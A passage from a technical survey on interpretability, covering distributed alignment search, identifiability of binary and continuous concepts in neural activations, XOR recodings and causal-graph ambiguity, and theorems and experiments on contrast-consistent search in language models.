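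Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call this strategy "what-then-where", because the researcher chooses the algorithm first and then looks for it in the activations. The researcher still needs labels, since the right answer after a swap depends on the source's A and the base's B. But a direction gets a good score only if the network's output responds to it. A later version of DAS by Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, also learns how many dimensions each variable needs. *Faithful Bi-Directional Model Steering via Distribution Matching and Distributed Interchange Interventions* describes DAS as the standard method for locating causal variables.

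Geiger and Wu's group tested DAS on a task with the same logical form as "Is Alice right?". The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. A small network learned the task perfectly. Three different algorithms could explain its success, and all three give the same answers on ordinary inputs.

| Variables in the hypothesised algorithm | Best DAS score, first layer | Best score when copying whole neurons |
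|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Whether the first pair matches | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Which object comes first | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Chance is about 0.5, so the swaps ruled out the third algorithm. The network's ordinary answers could not rule it out. In the third layer, the scores for all three algorithms were close to chance. The DAS scores are the best of three runs, measured on the training swaps.

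A perfect score does not guarantee that the network computes the hypothesised bit. The group also studied BERT, an early language model, after training it to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ by a single word. DAS found a part of the ninth layer that behaved like the bit "the first word implies the second", with a score of 1.00. But a second rotation split that part almost perfectly into two smaller parts that held the identities of the two words. BERT had stored both words together, and the later layers could work out the relation from them. In the network that compared pairs of objects, a similar attempt to split the "first pair matches" part failed. That failure is better evidence that this network computes the bit itself.

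### Binary switches for a classifier

DAS can only test concepts that the researcher has already thought of. Tran, Akimoto and colleagues had earlier tried to discover binary concepts from their influence on a classifier (*Unsupervised Causal Binary Concepts Discovery with VAE for Black-box Model Explanation*, 2021). They trained a second network to rebuild images from a few on-off switches and some continuous quantities. Each switch multiplies its own quantity, such as the length of a stroke, so turning the switch off removes the stroke.

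The training objective rewards accurate images and high mutual information I(γ; Y) between the switches γ and the classifier's output Y. This mutual information measures how much knowing the switches reduces uncertainty about the output. In the paper's causal graph, it equals the influence measured by intervening on the switches.

For a classifier of the letters A to F, the method found switches for a bottom stroke, a middle stroke and a right stroke. For an E, removing the bottom stroke changed the classifier's output to F, removing the middle stroke changed it to C, and adding a right stroke changed it to B. Without the reward for influence, training found no switches with a clear causal effect.

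Tran's group argued that independence is the wrong assumption for concepts like these. An E has both a middle and a bottom stroke, so the two strokes are correlated in any collection of letters that contains many Es. An independence objective would reject this pair even though the classifier may use both strokes, just as it rejects sentiment and Alice's verdict when she is usually right. The method therefore estimates how often each combination of switches occurs in the data. When the group instead assumed that the switches were independent, some training runs on handwritten digits gave high influence estimates for switches that rarely changed the classifier's answer.

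However, influence alone did not make the switches meaningful. One switch had a large effect, turning the digits 4, 7 and 9 into a 1, but it explained nothing about how the classifier recognises a 1. To avoid such switches, the group penalised edits that changed many pixels, and edits that added ink in one place while removing it in another. Their method edits images rather than activations, so it can show what a classifier responds to but not where the network represents it.

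### Causal differentiating concepts

Goyal, Daumé and colleagues (2025) applied a related idea to language model activations in *Causal Differentiating Concepts*. Their method uses no concept labels. It only requires dividing the inputs into behaviour classes, which a researcher can do by grouping the model's output probabilities.

Suppose a network recommends a film with low probability when its review is negative, medium probability when the review is positive but Alice calls it negative, and high probability when the review is positive and Alice calls it positive. Moving from the low class to the medium class requires a change in the review's sentiment, and moving from medium to high requires a change in what Alice calls it. A causal differentiating concept for two classes is one that must change to move an input from one class to the other, and whose change is sufficient to do so for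 at least some inputs.

The method assumes that the probability of behaviour class c is proportional to exp(w_c·z), where z is the vector of hidden concepts, so each concept adds a fixed amount to the log-odds between any two classes. It also assumes that every concept is the causal differentiating concept for some pair of classes, meaning that the two behaviours differ by a change in that concept alone.

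A small learned function turns the model's activation into a short vector ẑ, with one number for each concept. One part of the loss is the cross-entropy for predicting the behaviour class from ẑ. The other part is a contrastive term. For each pair of classes k and l, the method guesses a shift δ_kl that has only one non-zero entry, and minimises

min over i, j of ‖ẑ(l, j) − ẑ(k, i) − δ_kl‖²,

where i and j run over sampled inputs from classes k and l. Only the best-matching pair of inputs has to fit, because most pairs differ in several concepts at once. A constraint makes the shifts cover every entry of ẑ between them.

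Goyal's group proved that the first assumption determines the concepts up to an affine map, which can still mix them. Both assumptions together determine the concepts up to order and scale.

The film example shows which concepts each assumption excludes. The sparsity assumption excludes the pair "Alice is wrong" and "Alice says it is positive", because moving from medium to high would require changing both. It does not exclude the pair "the review is positive" and "Alice is wrong". Among positive reviews, Alice is wrong exactly when she says "negative", so changing that one bit also moves an input between medium and high. Only the log-odds assumption can exclude this pair. Under that assumption, Alice's verdict shifts the odds between high and medium in the same direction for every review, whereas "Alice is wrong" would have to shift them in opposite directions for positive and negative reviews.

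On synthetic data with two or three concepts, the correlation between the learned and true concepts averaged between 0.89 and 0.99, compared with 0.60 to 0.86 for versions without the contrastive term. The group then used real biographies with simulated behaviour, which depended on the person's gender and on whether their occupation had high, medium or low pay. Gender mattered only for medium pay. The table gives a disentanglement score, which is 1 when each learned number tracks a single concept.

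| Disentanglement | Behaviour prediction and reconstruction | With the contrastive term |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.18 | 0.91 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.06 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.05 | 0.86 |

For comparison, the two sparse autoencoder features that best predicted the behaviour in Llama scored at most 0.49. Using concept labels to choose the best feature for each concept raised this to 0.76. The new method has an advantage in this comparison because the sparse autoencoders were not trained to predict this behaviour.

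Goyal and colleagues designed the simulated behaviour to satisfy their sparsity assumption, so these results show that the method works when the assumption holds. In a case study of real behaviour, they grouped prompts by how likely Llama-3.1-8B was to refuse them. The two learned dimensions separated harmful, seemingly harmful and harmless prompts, and they interpreted the dimensions as harmfulness and topic. They had no true concepts to compare these with and no way to check the sparsity assumption. They also did not edit the model's activations. The interventions in the definition take place in a hypothetical model of the concepts, and the method learns only from observed inputs and behaviour, which are generally not enough to distinguish a cause from an effect.

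### The triviality theorem

The result of the swap test depends on how the researcher maps activations to variables. DAS uses rotations, but the general definition of a match between a network and a causal model allows any invertible map. With a flexible enough map, a researcher can find variables that no part of the network represents separately.

Suppose one part of an activation holds B, another holds "Alice is wrong", and no part holds A. Taking the XOR of the two parts recovers A. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, worked out how this recoding affects interventions. Setting A to 0 means copying B into the "Alice is wrong" part, because for a negative review she is wrong exactly when she says "positive". The edit depends on the current value of B, but the network's output still changes exactly as it should when A changes, so the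 swap test gives a perfect score.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this problem is very general. Their theorem covers any algorithm that solves a task and any network that meets five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite texts can.
- No two inputs have the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
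- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order of layers, to give each variable in the algorithm its own neuron and leave at least one spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer to every input.

Under these assumptions, some invertible map makes the network match the algorithm perfectly for every swap that uses values produced by real inputs. The proof builds the map layer by layer. Since different inputs produce different activations, the map can calculate the value each of the algorithm's variables should have and assign it to one coordinate. The spare coordinates keep the information that later layers need. After a swap, the map sends the new combination of values to an activation that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. The third assumption ensures that such an activation exists.

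For film reviews, the theorem implies that a network that always classifies sentiment correctly matches both an algorithm that computes A directly and one that first computes B and "Alice is wrong" and then XORs them. If the map is unrestricted, the swap test cannot show which of the two the network uses.

Sutter's group also found that gradient descent can learn such maps. They repeated the test with two pairs of objects but replaced the rotation with an invertible neural network. Scores no longer dropped at the third layer for either algorithm based on matching pairs. On a network with random weights, the most complex map scored over 80 percent.

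Later experiments used Pythia, a family of language models, and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The hypothesised algorithm has one binary variable for the order of the names. Complex maps reached near-perfect scores on untrained models of every size, although these models cannot do the task. They also matched the algorithm to trained versions of the two smallest models, which never learn the task. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

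### Linear maps, simplicity and generalisation

A natural response is to allow only linear maps, as DAS does. For the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the linear map's score roughly followed the model's own accuracy during training and was nearly perfect only at the end. A linear map also cannot compute the XOR of two separately stored bits. Geiger, Harding and Icard say that information a linear map can find is probably easy for later parts of a system to use. They know of no causal variable that a large pretrained language model stores non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do store sequences that way.

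Restricting the map to linear functions assumes in advance how networks encode concepts, which many researchers hope to settle by experiment. It also doesn't exclude every false match. Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so the map may have learned part of the task itself. Geiger and Wu's group had earlier seen a milder version of this on random networks, where DAS stayed at chance when the hidden layer was small but scored higher when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. A linear map can also find a direction for A XOR B if the network has one.

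One could instead allow complex maps but prefer simple ones. Hewitt and Liang faced the same choice when their larger probes memorised words, and Sutter's group points out that researchers never agreed on how much extra complexity a gain in accuracy justifies. Comparing a trained network with a random one avoids some of this difficulty. The largest map, with eight layers, matched the Pythia model at every stage of training, but maps with one or two layers matched it only after the model had trained for some time. That simpler maps became sufficient is evidence that training made the variable easier to find.

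A third proposal is to test the map on new kinds of input. Sutter's maps worked on unseen sentences that used familiar names, but scored low when the training and test sentences had no names in common. The theorem guarantees that a map exists for a known network and a known set of inputs, but not that anyone can learn it from a sample and use it on other inputs.

Geiger, Harding and Icard build their reply on this point. They compare the theorem to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who held that almost any physical system implements almost any computation if "implements" is defined loosely enough. They accept the conclusion for neural networks, because even a contrived map gives real control over the output. But they deny that every such map explains what the network does. People usually want an explanation to predict the network's behaviour on new inputs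 or after further training.

Their example is a child who can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation. If the child compares the pictures within each pair and then compares the results, the same method should work when arrows replace the faces. If it fails, the child's internal state did not represent "the same" in general. They cite experiments in which variables located by linear maps helped predict how language models handled changed versions of a task.

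They also stress that the contrived maps are hard to learn, but this is only partly right, because Sutter's group failed to learn a map for the algorithm that stores the first object but succeeded for the other two. Generalisation to new inputs is therefore a better defence than difficulty of learning, and a researcher can test it without first assuming that concepts are linear. The result still depends on which new inputs the researcher chooses. If Alice judges all the chosen reviews correctly, the test cannot distinguish a map for sentiment from a map for her verdict.

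## Can different concepts have the same independence and causal structure?

Different concepts can have the same independence and causal structure, as an example with two bits shows. Suppose half of all reviews are positive, so P(A = 1) = 0.5. Alice picks her verdict without reading the review and says "positive" 30 percent of the time, so P(B = 1) = 0.3. The table compares her verdict with whether she is wrong.

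| B | A XOR B | Requires | Probability | P(B) × P(A XOR B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | A = 0 | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 |
| 0 | 1 | A = 1 | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 |
| 1 | 0 | A = 1 | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 |
| 1 | 1 | A = 0 | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 |

The last two columns agree in every row, so B and A XOR B are independent. Whatever Alice says, she has an even chance of being wrong. Replacing A with A XOR B also loses no information, because B and A XOR B together determine A. "Alice is wrong" (A XOR B) is true as often as "the review is positive" (A). An objective that rewards independence and retained information therefore gives the same score to the pair (A, B) and the pair (A XOR B, B).

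Now suppose only 40 percent of reviews are positive. Alice is then wrong 60 percent of the time when she says "positive" and 40 percent of the time when she says "negative", so the two bits are dependent again. Overall, she is wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.46. If the bits were independent, she would say "positive" and be wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.46 = 0.138, but the actual probability is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18.

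The dependence is weak, though. The total correlation of B and A XOR B is 0.024 bits when 40 percent of reviews are positive, and about 0.0002 bits when 49 percent are. A standard significance test at the 5 percent level would need about 110 reviews for an even chance of detecting the dependence in the first case, and about 11,000 in the second.

### Yeredor's theorem

*Independent Component Analysis Over Galois Fields* (Yeredor, 2010) gives the exact conditions under which such replacements are possible. The key lemma for bits is that if U and V are independent and non-constant, and W = U XOR V, then V and W are independent exactly when U is fair (1 with probability 0.5).

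To prove it, let p be the probability that U = 1. When V = 0, W equals U, so W is 1 with probability p. When V = 1, W is the opposite of U, so W is 1 with probability 1 − p. Since V takes both values, V and W are independent exactly when p = 1 − p, which means p = 0.5.

The theorem extends this to K hidden bits, called sources, that are independent and not constant. Each of K observed bits is the XOR of some of the sources, and the mixing loses no information. If K is at least 2, the distribution of the observed bits determines how the sources were mixed, apart from the order of the sources, exactly when no source is fair.

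The lemma proves one direction, that if U is fair, the observed bits U XOR V and V have the same joint distribution as U and V. No amount of data can then show whether U and V were mixed.

The other direction uses entropy. If two independent bits are 1 with probabilities p and q, their XOR is 1 with a probability r that satisfies

1 − 2r = (1 − 2p)(1 − 2q).

When neither bit is fair or constant, both factors on the right lie strictly between −1 and 1 and neither is zero. So r is closer to 0.5 than p or q, and the XOR has higher entropy than either bit. For any mixing that loses no information, we can match each mixed bit with a different source that it contains. The sum of the entropies therefore rises unless every mixed bit is a single source. The joint entropy stays the same, so a higher sum means the mixed bits are dependent.

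The sums for Alice, who still says "positive" 30 percent of the time, show both cases:

| Sum of entropies, in bits | Half of reviews positive | 40 percent positive |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.881 | 1.852 |
| A XOR B and B | 1.881 | 1.877 |
| A and A XOR B | 2.000 | 1.966 |

The proof also suggests a way to find the sources. One of Yeredor's algorithms computes the entropy of every possible XOR of the observed bits and picks those with the lowest entropy, skipping any that can be made by XORing ones already picked. With 20 bits, it must compare over a million XORs.

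Yeredor also proved that if no source is fair, K mixed bits that are pairwise independent must be the sources themselves. In that case, a covariance penalty, which measures only pairwise dependence, works as well as a penalty on total correlation. In the earlier example, A, B and A XOR B were pairwise uncorrelated but had a total correlation of 1 bit only because A and B were both fair.

Fair bits play much the same role here as Gaussian sources do in ordinary ICA. A fair bit has the highest entropy of any bit, and a Gaussian has the highest entropy of any variable with the same variance. Mixing many sources also tends to produce something close to a fair bit under XOR and something close to a Gaussian under addition. But ordinary ICA still works with one Gaussian source, while a single fair bit breaks identifiability under XOR. This is because XORing a fair bit with another source V gives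 a fair bit that is independent of V, whereas adding a Gaussian source to a non-Gaussian V gives a sum that is correlated with V.

This is consistent with the guarantee for ordinary ICA, which can separate A and B in the coin-flip data even though both are fair. Ordinary ICA searches only over weighted sums of the activation's entries, and A XOR B isn't such a sum for the two-number activations used earlier.

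The problem is also specific to XOR. *Binary Independent Component Analysis with OR Mixtures* (Nguyen and Zheng, 2010) studies observed bits that are 1 when at least one of their sources is 1. It proves that the sources are identifiable up to order, even if some are fair, as long as none is constant and no two affect exactly the same observed bits. Two OR mixtures that share a source are always correlated. For example, if sources A and B are both fair, "A or B" and B are 1 together with probability 0.5, but independence would require 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375.

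### Counting the alternatives

Suppose all K bits are fair and independent. Each of the 2ᴷ combinations of their values then has the same probability. We can reassign the combinations to one another in any way, and the probabilities remain equal, so the new bits are also fair and independent. There are (2ᴷ)! ways to do this. Since the order of the bits and the swapping of 0 and 1 don't matter, we divide by K! × 2ᴷ:

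| Number of bits | Ways to reassign the combinations | Different sets of concepts | Sets that use only XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4! = 24 | 24/8 = 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 8! = 40,320 | 40,320/48 = 840 | 28 |

The three sets for two bits are the pairs we can form from A, B and A XOR B. With four bits there are about 54 billion sets. The counts include the original set.

Most of these alternatives are hard to describe. For example, if D is "the review is long", one of the 840 sets consists of A, B and a bit that equals D unless the review is positive and Alice says so, in which case it is the opposite of D. Preferring concepts with plain meanings rules out this set and many others, but it doesn't rule out "Alice is wrong".

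Yeredor's theorem rules out only recodings that use XOR. If A and B are equally common, a different recoding works even when no bit is fair. Suppose A, B and D are independent and P(A = 1) = P(B = 1) = 0.3. One new bit equals A for long reviews and B for short ones, and the other equals B for long reviews and A for short ones. The new bits have the same joint distribution as A and B among both long and short reviews, so the new bits and D are also independent.

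If all 2ᴷ combinations of bits have different probabilities, the only recodings that keep the bits independent are reordering them and swapping 0 and 1. This is because each combination can be identified by its probability. In the example with 40 percent positive reviews, the four probabilities are 0.42, 0.28, 0.18 and 0.12, so no other recoding of A and B keeps the bits independent. With many bits, however, some of the probabilities will be very close together.

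The new bits resemble "grue", an invented word for things that are green by day and blue at night. Ver Steeg, Brekelmans and colleagues (2017) use it in *Disentangled Representations via Synergy Minimization* to explain why independence is a poor guide to natural concepts. Which vocabulary is simpler depends on what people need to describe. A vocabulary with "grue" looks needlessly complicated to us, but it would be convenient in a world where poisonous jellyfish were grue and harmless ones were blue by day and green at night.

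They propose to minimise synergy, which is information that several concepts give together but not separately. If the data contain a star rating that depends only on A and a blog post that depends only on B, the pair A and B has no synergy, because each observation depends on one bit. With the pair A XOR B and B, predicting the rating requires both bits, and if A and B are fair, neither bit alone helps predict it. If the data instead record whether Alice's employer reprimands her for being wrong, A XOR B becomes the simpler concept.

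*Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (Zhang, Wang and Gu, 2026) proves a guarantee based on a related idea. The proof first shows that any rival explanation of the data must be one of the (2ᴷ)! reassignments, then uses which observations each bit affects to rule out rivals. The main condition is that no bit affects all the observations that another bit affects. This holds for A and B, since A affects only the rating and B only the blog post. It fails after the recoding, because B then affects both, including the rating, which is the only observation A XOR B affects.

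This condition removes all alternatives except reorderings and swaps of 0 and 1, and a further assumption about the direction of each effect removes the swaps. The hidden bits don't have to be independent, but the theorem needs at least 2K + 1 observed quantities, and each must follow a model of known form. Single entries of an activation usually respond to many concepts, so a researcher can't assume the condition on the lists holds for them.

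### Balancing a dataset makes the bits fair

Researchers often balance a dataset so that half its examples have each label. This prevents a readout that always outputs "yes" from scoring above 50 percent. But it also makes the label's two values equally likely, and in that case independence fails to identify the label.

For example, suppose 70 percent of the collected reviews are positive and Alice calls 30 percent of reviews positive, regardless of their sentiment. She is wrong about 70 percent of the reviews she calls negative and only 30 percent of those she calls positive, so B and A XOR B are dependent. If the researcher discards positive reviews until half the remaining ones are positive, Alice is wrong half the time in both groups and the dependence disappears.

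Farquhar's group balanced the labels and made Alice say "positive" for a randomly chosen half of the questions. A and B are then both fair, so an independence objective could not choose between the three pairs of concepts. The design was still sensible for testing whether methods confuse the two concepts.

Leaving the data unbalanced only partly solves the problem. Slight imbalances are hard to detect, as the example with 49 percent positive reviews shows, and very large ones caused problems for several unsupervised methods in the tests by Canavan's group. Imbalance also doesn't help if the intended concepts are correlated. When Alice judges nine in ten reviews correctly, the independent bits are A and "Alice is wrong". Since A is fair, by the lemma B can replace it, which explains why both pairs that include "Alice is wrong" had a total correlation of zero.

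### Three causal graphs for the same data

Knowing that one variable is an effect of two others doesn't settle the matter either, because the data may not show which one is the effect. Suppose a website displays Alice's verdict beside each review and sometimes adds a red flag, Y. In the data, A and B are fair and independent, and Y = A XOR B. Three different arrangements could have produced these data:

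- Alice flips a coin to choose her verdict, and the website adds a flag when the verdict doesn't match the review. A and B cause Y.
- The website assigns flags by coin flip, and Alice reads each review but misreports it when there is a flag. A and Y cause B.
- Coin flips determine both the flag and Alice's verdict, and the reviewer then agrees with Alice unless there is a flag. B and Y cause A.

In each case, the same four combinations of A, B and Y each occur with probability 0.25. Any two of the variables are independent, and together they determine the third. A researcher who sees only the data can't tell which arrangement produced them.

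Marx, Gretton and Mooij (2020), in *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions*, studied this problem in general and traced the first such example to Bernstein in 1927. Many methods for inferring causes from data assume faithfulness, which means that every independence in the data reflects a missing connection in the causal graph. Since every pair here is independent, such a method would draw no arrows. Marx and colleagues proved that when three variables are independent in pairs but not jointly, and no other variable can account for their dependence, one of the three must be an effect of the other two, and showed that the data don't determine which one.

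Random errors don't necessarily help. If the website's software makes a mistake one time in ten, so that Y = A XOR B XOR E with P(E = 1) = 0.1, any two of the three variables are still independent. The error E is also independent of each pair, so each variable can still be written as the XOR of the other two and a random error.

The symmetry breaks when the bits are unfair. *Causal Discovery in a Binary Exclusive-or Skew Acyclic Model* (Inazumi, Washio and colleagues, 2014) considers binary variables that each equal some function of earlier variables, XORed with an independent error. It proves that the causal order is identifiable if every error is 1 with a probability strictly between 0 and 0.5. Probabilities between 0.5 and 1 are covered too, since we can flip both the error and the function. For a variable with no causes, the error is the variable's own randomness, so a fair A violates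 this condition.

Their method looks for a variable that depends on others and causes none of them. The probability that such a variable is 1, given all the others, must always be one of two numbers that add up to 1. For the software with a 10 percent error rate, and 30 percent positive verdicts, the numbers are:

| Variable, given the other two | 40 percent of reviews positive | Half of reviews positive |
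|---|---|---|
| Y (flag) | 0.10 or 0.90 | 0.10 or 0.90 |
| A (review) | 0.07 or 0.86 | 0.10 or 0.90 |
| B (verdict) | 0.05 or 0.79 | 0.05 or 0.79 |

When 40 percent of reviews are positive, only Y passes the test. When half are positive, A also passes, and the data no longer determine whether the flag depends on the review or the other way around.

An intervention can answer the question without assuming anything about frequencies. Suppose a researcher changes one review from negative to positive, keeps all the coin flips the same, and lets everything that depends on the review change accordingly. In this example, the software makes no errors.

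| Arrangement | Alice's verdict | Flag |
|---|---|---|
| A and B cause Y | stays the same | changes |
| A and Y cause B | changes | stays the same |
| B and Y cause A | stays the same | stays the same |

The researcher must compare the same review before and after the edit. If they instead made every review positive and collected new data, the first two arrangements would give identical results, because in both the flag would appear exactly when Alice said "negative". Distinguishing them would then require a second experiment that fixed Alice's verdict. If she was made to say "positive", the flag and the review would be exact opposites in the first arrangement and independent in the second.

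Editing text in this way shows how the data arise, but a network may represent them differently. The result of intervening on a network also depends on how the researcher maps activations to concepts, and an unrestricted map can make any of the three graphs fit.

### When an affine readout can output an XOR

A readout of the form sigmoid(w·h + b) can't express every recoding, and this restriction can rule out alternatives to the intended concepts. For example, if the activation h consists of the values of the two bits A and B, no choice of w and b gives A XOR B. The same is true of the two-number activations used earlier.

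The restriction is enough to identify A and B here, even when each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Two bits have 16 yes-or-no functions, and an affine readout with a threshold can express all of them except XOR and its negation. Among the remaining 14, A and B are the only independent pair of non-constant functions, apart from changing their order or swapping 0 and 1. For instance, "A and B" is statistically dependent on both A and B.

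The protection disappears if the activation also includes the product ab, which is 1 when the review is positive and Alice says so. For bits,

A XOR B = a + b − 2ab.

With activation (a, b, ab), weights (4, 4, −8) and bias −2, the readout works perfectly:

| a | b | ab | Score | Output p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0.12 |

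The network therefore doesn't need a feature for "Alice is wrong". Any third entry works if it depends on a and b in a way that isn't purely additive. We can write every function of two bits as c₀ + c₁a + c₂b + c₃ab, and a readout that also has access to a and b can recover ab from the function's value whenever c₃ isn't zero. A single unit that outputs a + b − 1 when this is positive and 0 otherwise computes ab. Such units, called rectified linear units, are common in neural networks.

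XORs of more bits require more from the activation. For three bits, the formula is

A XOR B XOR D = a + b + d − 2ab − 2ad − 2bd + 4abd,

so the activation must also carry information about all three bits acting together. An XOR of K bits has 2ᴷ − 1 terms.

Adding the XOR as a separate entry also changes what ordinary ICA finds. If A and B are fair and the activation is (a, b, A XOR B), the three entries are uncorrelated and equally non-Gaussian, and every blend of them is closer to a Gaussian. So ICA returns all three, without marking any of them as derived from the other two.

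### Two theorems about contrast-consistent search

The logical approach has the same problem as the independence approach, as Farquhar and colleagues proved for CCS. In their first theorem, they prove that for any function f that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, some readout has zero loss and answers every question with f's value. For example, f could be "Alice says the review is positive".

The proof constructs this readout by setting p(x+) = f for the text that ends in "positive" and p(x−) = 1 − f for the other. The consistency loss, [p(x+) − (1 − p(x−))]², is then [f − f]² = 0. The confidence loss, min{p(x+), p(x−)}², is also 0 because one of f and 1 − f is always 0. CCS's prediction is the average of p(x+) and 1 − p(x−), which is (f + f)/2 = f. Neither loss can be negative, so this readout is optimal for any binary feature f.

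A sigmoid never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so real readouts can only approach zero loss. The second theorem covers readouts of any confidence. For any readout p and any function g that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, there is another readout with exactly the same loss as p whose answers match g. This readout replaces both of p's probabilities with 1 minus their value on every question where p's answer disagrees with g, and keeps p's probabilities on the rest.

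This theorem needs a small correction to the loss. The original confidence loss rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1, so a readout restricted to one constant output would do best at 0.4 instead of 0.5. Farquhar's group therefore used

min{p(x+), p(x−), 1 − p(x+), 1 − p(x−)}².

If p(x+) = 0.9 and p(x−) = 0.2, replacing each probability p with 1 − p gives 0.1 and 0.8. The consistency loss and the corrected confidence loss both stay at 0.01, but the original confidence loss falls from 0.04 to 0.01.

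The theorems prove that these readouts exist as functions, but not that an affine readout can express them or that training will find them. The XOR formula makes the first limit more precise. To output f for the text ending in "positive" and 1 − f for the other text, a readout must detect whether the ending agrees with f, which is the negation of their XOR.

Suppose the activation is just one vector for f plus another for the ending. Subtracting the averages removes the vector for the ending, so h+ and h− become identical for each question and p(x+) = p(x−). The original loss is then (2p − 1)² + p², which can't be less than 0.2. An affine readout can get close to zero loss only if the activation contains an interaction between f and the ending. The same is true of the review's sentiment and Alice's opinion. CCS can therefore confuse the two when the network represents agreement with both,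 but it probably can't find most arbitrary functions of the questions.

Farquhar et al. point out that a readout that seems to report Alice's opinion may only detect whether two occurrences of the words "positive" and "negative" in the text match, without any representation of what Alice believes.

### Continuous features and recovery up to linear mixing

For continuous features, there are infinitely many alternatives. Suppose two sources are independent and continuous. We can replace each value by its percentile, and then by the value at that percentile of a standard Gaussian. This gives two independent standard Gaussians, whose joint distribution stays the same when we rotate them by any angle. If we then reverse the first two steps, we get two new sources with the same joint distribution as the originals, but each new source generally depends on both originals.

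Nonlinear ICA, which allows any invertible mixing, therefore has no unique solution. Squires and Ravikumar credit this result to Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999). It does not apply to ordinary ICA, which allows only linear mixing, because the steps before and after the rotation are nonlinear.

In 2019, Locatello and colleagues used a similar argument to prove an impossibility result about disentanglement, the attempt to learn a representation in which each number tracks one factor behind the data. If the factors are independent and continuous, infinitely many representations that mix all the factors fit the data as well as the disentangled one does. So no method can identify the disentangled representation from unlabelled data without further assumptions about the model or the data. Farquhar's group compare their theorems to this result.

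Even a single binary concept can be ambiguous when its link to the observations is noisy. To adapt an example from Squires and Ravikumar, suppose 75 percent of films are good, good films get a positive review two-thirds of the time, and bad films never do. Half of all reviews are then positive. We would see the same data if the only hidden concept were the review's sentiment and half of reviews were positive. After a negative review, a readout of film quality should output 0.5, while a readout of sentiment should output 0.

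Recent theory gives better guarantees for trained networks, but they usually stop at linear mixing. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, consider a classifier whose true label probabilities are softmax(W*z), where z is a vector of hidden quantities and softmax turns scores into probabilities. Let n′ be the number of independent directions in z that affect the labels. If the activation h has at least n′ dimensions, then every readout and activation pair that minimises the cross-entropy satisfies

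h(z) = Az + ν(z).

The matrix A is unknown, and ν(z) is a part of the activation that the classifier's output layer ignores. For example, training might produce z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂ instead of z₁ and z₂, because the output layer can undo this mixing. An affine readout trained with labels can undo it too, but without labels nobody knows which combination is a concept. ν(z) can be any function of z, so it could contain the product that makes an XOR readable.

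If the activation has fewer than n′ dimensions, the best solution is generally not linear. In experiments with n′ = 8, Zhou and Klindt compared linear and nonlinear networks with 2 to 10 dimensions. The nonlinear networks fitted the labels better below 8 dimensions, and both fitted them almost perfectly with 8 or more.

Recovering individual quantities requires more assumptions. Zhou and Klindt prove that each unit matches one hidden quantity if the activation has exactly the right number of dimensions, its entries can't be negative, and training favours small activations. They also assume a particular distribution of the hidden quantities within each class. Another result allows more hidden quantities than dimensions, under conditions like those given earlier for sparse features.

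In *Concept Component Analysis*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) study language models, assuming that hidden discrete concepts produce both the text so far and the next token. They show that the activation used to predict the next token is approximately a linear mixture of the logarithms of the concepts' probabilities given the text. This result requires that the tokens are varied enough, that the text leaves almost no doubt about the concepts, and that each token gives little information about them. The same activations can be unmixed in many ways, so they also assume that only a few concepts are active in any text.

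*I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025), an earlier version of this theory, is more directly useful for labelled readouts. It shows that, under similar assumptions, an affine readout can separate two texts that differ in only one binary concept. The researcher still has to supply the pair and decide which concept should differ.

These assumptions about language models don't favour the pair (A, B) over the pair (A XOR B, B). Both pairs describe the same hidden situations, so the text leaves the same amount of doubt about each pair, and each token is equally informative about both. The theory relates a given list of concepts to the activations, but it doesn't determine whether "the review is positive" or "Alice is wrong" belongs on the list.

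## Which readouts does unsupervised training find in real networks?

An unintended readout matters in practice only if the network's activations contain it and training finds it. Experiments on language models show that both can happen, and that training is much more likely to find some unintended readouts than others. This difference could not be predicted from the theorems alone.

### Banana, shed and Alice

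Farquhar and colleagues tested CCS on the language models Chinchilla (70 billion parameters), T5-11B (11 billion) and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B trained further to follow instructions. They compared it with two simpler methods that also need no labels and that start from the difference h+ − h− between the two activations in each contrast pair. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which these differences vary most, and k-means sorts the differences into two clusters. Logistic regression with labels served as a ceiling, and a readout with random weights as a floor.

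Each method ran with 50 random seeds, and the results include every run. Burns and colleagues kept only the run with the lowest loss, so their results don't show how much the outcome depends on the starting weights.

The first experiment gave Chinchilla IMDb reviews, each followed by a statement of the review's sentiment. With this ordinary prompt, all three unsupervised methods classified sentiment well. The researchers then added the word "Banana" to the end of both texts in half of the pairs, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on sentiment fell to chance, 50 percent. PCA and k-means now separated the pairs by the added word. The CCS runs split into groups, and many runs identified the added word with 100 percent accuracy.

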